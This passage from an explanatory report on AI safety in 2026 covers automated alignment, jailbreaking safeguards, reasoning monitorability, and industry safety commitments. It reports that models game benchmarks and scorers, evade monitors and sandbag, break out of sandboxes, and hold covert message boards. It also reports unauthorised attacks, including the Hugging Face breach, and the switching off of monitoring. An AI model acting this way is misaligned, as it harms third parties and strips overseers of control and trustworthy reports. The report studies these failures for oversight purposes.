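In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received only some of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on the Petri audit to 65%, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This setup is closer to the real problem of using one frontier model to align its successor, but the two models were almost equally capable. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing the audit score that Chen and colleagues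 reported, so the result is weaker evidence of general improvement than the results on the hidden benchmarks.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that people could tell which AI-written proposals were right. On these tasks people mostly could, because they had a benchmark to score the proposals. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, usually by rerunning a method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the methods they reported came from cheating. They caution that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. The experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up work on known, measurable failures, but it doesn't show whether AI can help with the failures that appear late, which are the ones Yudkowsky worries about most.

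### Safeguards against misuse

An aligned model might still help a terrorist. Developers try to prevent this by training models to refuse and by adding classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to defeat these safeguards. They look for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets a model to comply with many kinds of harmful request.

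AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that the experts needed about 40 times as much effort for requests about biological misuse on one leading model as on another released six months earlier. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to a government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI attributes most of the variation in safeguards to how much effort and money companies put into them. This is useful evidence that work on safeguards can succeed, because it links a measured improvement to something companies can choose to do.

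But the experts eventually found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The need for several hours of skilled work would probably stop an impulsive or unskilled person but not a determined group, and one person who finds a jailbreak can share it with others, who can use it until the developer fixes it. Automation could also replace this work. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The 40-fold figure comes from one pair of models in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it would be wrong to apply it to safeguards in general.

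The gains can also reverse. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found two of its late-2026 models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, easier to jailbreak in some ways than their predecessors. The company responded by making them refuse a wider range of high-risk requests.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are harder to protect because users can remove the safeguards. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found that it worked, but that further training by someone else might undo the protection.

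#### How much help a model would give

The value of a biological safeguard depends on how much a model would help somebody if nothing blocked it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured this help in 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group used the internet alone, and the other also used leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

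Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few succeeded that the difference means very little. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even when they didn't finish. But both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

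If AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by *R*, a perfect safeguard would prevent a share 1 − 1/*R* of novices' AI-assisted successes. That share is about 30% at the central estimate, 62% at the top of the range, and zero at the bottom. The calculation leaves out people who would attempt an attack only because AI made it seem possible, and preventing those attempts could be a large part of a safeguard's value.

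The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices the skills of a virologist. Those models already did better than experts on some written biology tests, so such tests are a poor guide to what novices can do in a laboratory with a model's help. The trial is much weaker evidence about late 2026, because models have improved since and people have had more practice in using them. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they didn't study trained biologists, who could make better use of a model's advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

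### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning in words, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers can have a second AI read it and alert them if the model is planning something it shouldn't. The experiment on scheming depended on being able to read this reasoning, and OpenAI warned at the time that the field was unprepared for models that recognised when they were being tested and whose reasoning people couldn't read.

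By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card (the developer's safety report on a model), as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines "monitorability" as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. Astra was less likely than Sol to include such information, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

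Astra was also much better at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. OpenAI tested this on more than 13,000 tasks. For reasoning of moderate length, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra followed instructions to change how it reasoned 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning at all.

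In most of these experiments, OpenAI had instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so the results show what it can do, not how often it would evade monitoring unprompted. The company found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI also simulated about 54,000 of its own programming tasks and recorded 34 serious warnings of misbehaviour for Astra, compared with 73 for Sol. The lower count is encouraging, but if the warnings depended partly on the models' written reasoning, some of the difference could be because Astra revealed less.

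Part of the concern is that OpenAI built Astra with "recurrent depth", which lets the model process information repeatedly inside the network before it writes the next word. Forkast blames this design for making Astra's reasoning harder to read. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less sure that it had affected Astra itself. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models did all their reasoning out of sight. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, wants an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning readable. Such a standard would require companies to give up a more efficient design, so this technical safeguard depends on their restraint.

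The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI found that it showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some experiments. It scored about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores represent a decline, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. He still expects monitors to catch some attempts at sabotage if they can see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI is also studying monitors that look at activity inside the network. Such methods may replace the oversight developers are losing, but they have to work before the written reasoning stops being useful.

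### Attacks nobody asked for

OpenAI's finding that Astra was better aligned than Sol seems to conflict with a test that AISI published the same month. AISI gave models a cybersecurity task in a simulation and watched whether they attacked anything outside the permitted targets. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which hides harmful code in software that others rely on. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

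Astra often asked for permission first, which the earlier models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. When AISI said explicitly that everything not on a list was out of bounds, the attacks became much rarer but didn't stop.

AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so 29.2% measures how much the other safeguards have to stop, not the rate to expect from the product. AISI thinks the main limitation is that the models may have realised they were in a simulation. This could bias the result in either direction, because a model might behave better if it expects scrutiny, or worse if it believes nobody can get hurt.

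Both findings about Astra can be true, because a model can misbehave less often in everyday programming and more often in a rare situation where its task rewards breaking in. Astra may also have completed more attacks partly because it was better at them. The rare situation may matter more than the average for the risk of catastrophe, so a developer who reports only an overall rate of misbehaviour could miss the most important change.

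The potential damage is also growing. In December 2026 AISI reported that Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network with strong defences in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours, at a cost of $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important caveats: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start. Even so, a safeguard that fails as often as last year's now leaves more risk, because the model is more capable.

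### Whether safety work can backfire

Safety work could speed up the development of dangerous AI. Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to sell, and the revenue pays for larger models. The automated alignment researchers could contribute more directly, because agents that propose a training method, test it and try again could use the same loop to improve capabilities. TechCrunch covered the experiment under the headline *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026).

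The reply is that companies are already automating capability research, whether or not alignment projects go ahead. OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement, its first release at that level. Chen and colleagues warn that even automated alignment work may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. If that happens, refusing to automate alignment research would leave it further behind. The reply is less convincing for work that makes AI agents reliable enough to run unsupervised for days, because companies want such agents for commercial reasons and the agents could speed up research of every kind.

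A safety project can speed up AI and still be worth funding. Suppose it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point but brings dangerous systems two months closer, and each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 points. The project then lowers the risk by 0.8 points overall. It would raise the risk only if each lost month added more than 0.5 points. A funder who can't estimate these effects could favour work that does little to advance capabilities, such as misuse classifiers or better ways to detect hidden goals.

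On current evidence, false assurance is the more serious worry. After its models broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A developer that trusts such checks may release a model it would otherwise have held back, or give it more access.

A clean test result is stronger evidence of safety when the test is more likely to catch a real problem. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test would catch the flaw 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If the model often recognises the test and hides the flaw, so that the test would catch it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. A developer who assumes a 90% detection rate when the real rate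 is 20% will therefore underestimate the remaining risk about sevenfold.

The clean result still lowered the risk estimate in both cases, so the damage comes from overconfidence in the test. Without the test, the flaw would remain and developers would have no chance of finding it. They can instead measure how often their tests work. In an auditing game, one team deliberately gives a model a flaw, and another team tries to find it without knowing what the flaw is. AISI has used such a game to compare ten methods of detecting models that underperform on purpose.

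Developers can also recreate past incidents. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, to see whether a model will go outside the permitted targets to find one. AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable in designing its simulations, but says that spotting failures no previous model has shown is still an urgent, unsolved problem. Auditing games share this limitation, because people can plant only the flaws they have thought of. Tests are therefore likely to detect a higher share of planted flaws than of new ones.

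## Checking whether safety commitments are kept

A test that finds a flaw lowers the risk only if somebody acts on the result. Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework, a set of rules specifying which safeguards dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. The companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them, so anyone relying on a framework has to check both what the company promised and what it did.

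### How a framework should work

A company identifies a way its models could cause great harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold at which that harm becomes realistic. It tests each new model against the threshold. If a model crosses it, the company must put specific safeguards in place. A company that can't do so must hold back the release or stop training. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and also during development if the model reaches "Critical".

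Any of these steps can fail even if the others work.

| Step | What to check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Whether an outsider could tell that a model had crossed it | The company loosens the definition as a model gets close |
| Evaluation | Who ran the tests, on which version of the model | The company releases a stronger version than the one it tested |
| Safeguard | Whether it covers the company's own use of the model | It protects the product but is off during training and testing |
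| Decision to stop | Who can stop a run, and how quickly | An alert arrives and the run continues |
| Restart | Who has confirmed the repair | Only the company has checked it |

Companies mostly control all five steps. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, propose dividing the work. Developers would map each route from a dangerous capability to harm and estimate its probability, independent experts would audit the estimates, and regulators would compare them with limits set in advance. They also point out that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate. A model might be very good at virology and still add little risk if its safeguards work, so a threshold based only on test scores can be too strict or too lax.

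### Why a company might break its own rules

Suppose two companies sell similar models, and each can either keep its safeguards, which slows it down, or cut them. With invented numbers, their profits might be:

| | B keeps safeguards | B cuts safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 12 |
| **A cuts safeguards** | A earns 12, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

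Whatever B does, A earns 2 more by cutting its safeguards, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cut and each earns 6, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept their safeguards. A promise doesn't change these payoffs, but an expected fine of more than 2 makes keeping the safeguards more profitable. If inspectors catch a quarter of the companies that cut, the fine has to be more than 8. If they catch almost all of them, a fine slightly above 2 is enough, so better inspection can make up for smaller fines.

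The table counts only profits, but a company's owners and staff would also suffer in a catastrophe. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman included this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a model of a race between *n* teams to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of precaution, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. Its AI is then safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. The number *e* measures the enmity between teams. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

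If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses

*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1.

A team's precautions matter only if it wins. More rivals make each team less likely to win, so each has less reason to be careful and takes fewer precautions.

If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses

*s* = (its lead over the runner-up) / *e*, again up to 1.

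If the leader took more precautions than that, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own and overtaking. The average risk of disaster for *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1 is:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |

Information raises the danger in this model because teams that know the race is close also know that a small cut in precautions could decide it. This is a reason to be careful about publishing detailed capability scores, but not to keep safeguards secret, because the information in the model is only about capability. An inspector who confirmed that a rival was keeping its safeguards could make a company more willing to keep its own, a possibility Armstrong and his co-authors left out. They also assumed a single race with one winner, whereas real companies compete repeatedly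 and can respond to what their rivals did last time.

Anthropic's framework originally committed the company to pause training if it couldn't provide the safeguards a model required. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The revised policy closely resembles the formula above, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Anthropic made the change openly, but rivals have little reason to rely on a pledge that a company can withdraw once keeping it becomes a disadvantage. Anyone monitoring a framework should therefore keep old versions and check whether the company weakened a rule shortly before one of its models would have triggered it.

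### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied instead on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. The agents could install software only through Artifactory, an internally hosted service with its own internet connection.

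According to OpenAI, the trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run couldn't reach a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had found a way to make Artifactory fetch material from the internet, and around then an internal team saw some of this activity. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop it.

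Heavy use by the agents crashed Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator access, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage still didn't understand why the message board mattered.

The next day an agent set up a new board by writing messages in folder names. OpenAI later let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

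Many of these agents were working on tasks that probably had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But some had read about ExploitGym online and inferred that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag. They divided up the work of fooling it. Some tried to replace the target software with an easier version, and others tried to alter the records of their own actions or tamper with the scoring. METR concluded that the attack grew out of this effort and was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation that agents were looking for answers to copy. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so the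 ones the agents already had would have passed.

On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them on the board. The next day an agent uploaded a file that, when processed, made Hugging Face's servers reveal some of their passwords. Agents then used another flaw to run commands on those servers. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also copied four private code repositories and some private data related to the tests.

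Some agents refused to take part. One noted that an attack on Hugging Face was outside its instructions and stopped, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as authorisation and carried on.

Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July, when agents were also gaining administrator access to some of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI began shutting down the tests the same day, connected the two incidents on 20 July, and told the public on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

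#### Did the safeguards fail?

The sandbox failed because the agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which can happen to a careful company. The decision not to stop the run on 27 June is harder to excuse, because staff had already found the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

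OpenAI also had safeguards that might have prevented the attack, but it wasn't using them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the monitors that read its models' reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may overstate how well the safeguards would have worked. But if they are even roughly right, OpenAI could have removed much of the risk by using safeguards it already had.

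Someone could also argue that efforts to detect and stop the intrusion worked. Hugging Face noticed the intruders, and OpenAI identified its own role within about a day of its alert, shut down the model and published a long account. OpenAI reported that its customers' data was not affected. People learned about a serious failure while they could still respond, as Collier hoped gradual progress would allow.

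But OpenAI didn't stop the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish. The alert a week later came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI, 11 days after they had regained access to the internet. In that time, a more capable system could have copied itself somewhere OpenAI couldn't reach. OpenAI responded quickly and fairly openly after 19 July, but it had failed to prevent the attack and missed the first chances to stop it. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last.

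#### Who checked OpenAI's account

METR's report is the best outside check on the incident, but OpenAI limited what it could cover. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. It could also redact non-public information, although METR says any redactions important to the conclusions were disclosed. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were outside the scope, so the public has only OpenAI's account of why staff let the run continue in June.

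METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in affected its judgement when drafting the report, though it stands by its conclusions. Any investigator who needs an invitation will face this pressure, however honest they are. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would need, among other things, the ability to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

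### Pauses, restarts and new incidents

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward stage of training, for models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also clarified who could stop a run or approve a restart. After the most serious alerts, staff now had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

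The new system faced a test on 20 September, when an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours before intervening. Detection was much faster than in July, but if the state is right, stopping the run took about four times as long as OpenAI's limit for its most serious alerts.

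OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environment, and they succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could do it with more effort.

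Trying to break a repair before restarting is good practice, but OpenAI judged the results itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had separately found several weaknesses during a pilot review. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they hadn't verified this by late October.

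OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests showed that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its authorisation. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a test result can stop a frontier release, because a company gives up revenue when it cancels a product but can often catch up after a pause of a few weeks. However, OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra within a few months. Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks in August, in addition to the November delay described earlier. Its new policy hadn't required the August pause, so companies can be more careful than they have committed to be in writing. Once a failure becomes public, lawsuits and lost customers make it more expensive to continue, which changes the payoffs in the two-company table.

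More incidents came to light at several companies. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) described unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during security tests. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a model entering outside systems without permission (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026). Meta found a similar problem. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

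It is hard to tell from the published numbers whether things are getting better. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by mid-November but had told California's investigators of more than 80, according to the state. It had also notified over 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These figures count different things, and a company that searches harder will find more incidents. A useful measure would be escapes per million agent runs, counted by an outsider using a fixed definition of an escape.

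Outsiders are getting somewhat better access to AI systems. Inc. Russia describes a pilot in which OpenAI will let four research organisations, including METR and Apollo, study its experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. But Apollo can examine only the models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. These limits may cause evaluators to miss the problems the company least wants them to find.

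### What the law can compel

The European Union has the broadest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. The maximum fine for a company breaking these rules is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, that is $1.2 billion, enough to change the payoffs if the Commission is likely to detect violations. However, the Act excludes most research and testing before a model goes on the market. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face, the worst failure of 2026, was never going to be put on the market, so the strongest of these powers may not apply to models like it.

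California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The act makes voluntary frameworks partly enforceable, because a company that ignores its published rules can be fined. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and companies still write their own rules. The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and an AI deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only in some circumstances. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, might not qualify.

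Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. These could address the biggest weakness in the frameworks, which is that companies assess their own work, provided that auditors can choose what to examine and speak to staff without a manager present. But companies replace their leading models every few months, so they may release several more before the audits begin.

At the White House in September 2026, major AI companies also signed an accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. It could still be useful if it gives customers and investors a standard for criticising companies that fall short.

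#### California's lawsuit

By late 2026 the most important attempt at enforcement relied on older, more general laws. On 16 November California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta, who called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and discouraging staff from speaking up about safety. The attack had already led 15 states to demand answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

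OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. No court has yet tested the allegations, and some of the facts are in dispute. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes an internal alert first, then a conversation with Hugging Face that confirmed the connection. A trial could settle such questions because a court, unlike METR, can order a company to hand over records and make its staff testify.

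The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, too little to matter to OpenAI. A court could count many more violations, such as one for each customer it found OpenAI had misled. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he objects to, and wants a judge to order changes to those practices. The order to change practices would probably matter most, because it could set conditions on how OpenAI tests its models. But a lawsuit can take years, and it usually begins after the harm has occurred.

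### How aviation and nuclear power became safer

Commercial flying became far safer while airlines competed fiercely. The MIT researcher Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimated that passengers worldwide faced a one in 350,000 chance of dying per boarding in 1968–1977, and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Institutions contributed to this improvement, along with more reliable engines and better training. Independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, and pilots can report their own mistakes without punishment. Regulators also require manufacturers to show that any failure likely to destroy an aircraft would happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

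Aviation regulators can also ground a fleet, as authorities around the world did with Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. That case shows how the system can go wrong, because the American regulator had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. They had a strong reason to take part, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. But the institute's criticisms of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had little effect for years. It closed only when the government's regulator learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered it to shut down in 1987. AI companies have a similar interest in each other's conduct, since an attack by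 one company's agents damages trust in all of them. The nuclear case suggests that AI companies will inspect each other more effectively if someone outside the industry can close them down.

Touzet and colleagues think these industries improved partly because they estimated risk carefully. They compared five fields, including finance and submarine operations, and found that each combined probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. Nuclear engineers can base such guarantees on a reactor's physics, but AI developers can't yet offer an equivalent for a network that nobody designed part by part. Perrow's warning about complex systems therefore applies especially strongly to AI.

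Aviation also had decades to learn from crashes while the basic design of airliners changed slowly, whereas an AI company may replace its model before investigators finish studying the last failure. And as Yudkowsky points out, no one could learn from a failure that killed everyone. But AI investigators have a large advantage over crash investigators, who can't repeat a crash to see what would have prevented it. With the access METR asked for, AI investigators could run the same model through the same situation thousands of times, changing one safeguard at a time.

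AI also lacks an authority with the power to halt a run, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. If an inspector had discovered the message board on 27 June, none of the AI-specific laws described here would clearly have let them order OpenAI to stop the run that day.

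## Calculating what a delay is worth

An inspector with the power to stop a training run could give safety researchers more time. How much that time lowers the risk depends on what they achieve with it. If they learn nothing that makes later models safer, a delay mostly means living with the current models for longer.

### From hazard to probability

Adding up the hazard rate (the monthly chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet) over a period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe during that period is

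*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives *H* = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. Working backwards, a probability of 75% means e^(−*H*) is 0.25, so *H* is ln 4, or about 1.39.

Halving the cumulative hazard reduces a large probability of catastrophe by less than half. If safety research halves a cumulative hazard of 1.39, the probability falls from 75% to 50%, and a second halving brings it to 29%. When the risk is small, halving the hazard roughly halves the probability.

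### Running a model and building a stronger one

Slowing down affects two kinds of danger differently. State hazard comes from using a model of a given capability, and it grows with every month the model is in use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes. Gan (2026) takes this distinction from Bostrom in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

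Suppose developers would take 12 months to reach some level of capability, and each kind of danger would add 0.6 to the cumulative hazard. If they take 24 months, they run dangerous models for twice as long but take the same steps:

| | From running models | From advancing | Total *H* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 24 months, no safety progress | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 83% |
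| 24 months, research halves all hazards | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 59% |

In this invented example, the slower path is safer only if the extra research removes more than a third of the hazard. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, proves more generally that if safety research produces nothing, a constant limit on the compute for capability research raises the total risk.

He also finds an exception in his main scenario, where a year's pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research is useless. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels. But this assumes that taking a step quickly doesn't make it more dangerous. If rushing makes mistakes more likely, the unused compute that builds up during a pause could increase the risk.

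### How productive safety research has to be

Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone called the Automated Coder. It ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A developer divides its compute between serving customers, capability research and safety research, and its total compute doubles every six months.

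At any moment the hazard is

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed of advance) × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the danger of running the current model, *k* is the danger of each unit of added capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Whenever *S* grows by ln 2, about 0.69, the hazard halves, and it stays halved for every later model. Safety productivity is how quickly a given amount of research adds to *S*.

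A regulator makes two promises. One is a ceiling on the hazard, at 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, which is about a 4.8% chance of catastrophe per month. The other is a deadline, under which no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, in case a rival country overtakes. Gan then works out whether anyone could keep both:

1. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
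2. Dividing by 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. At the productivity Gan assumes, with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months. All of them take about 17.2 months.
4. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available.
5. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as Gan assumes.

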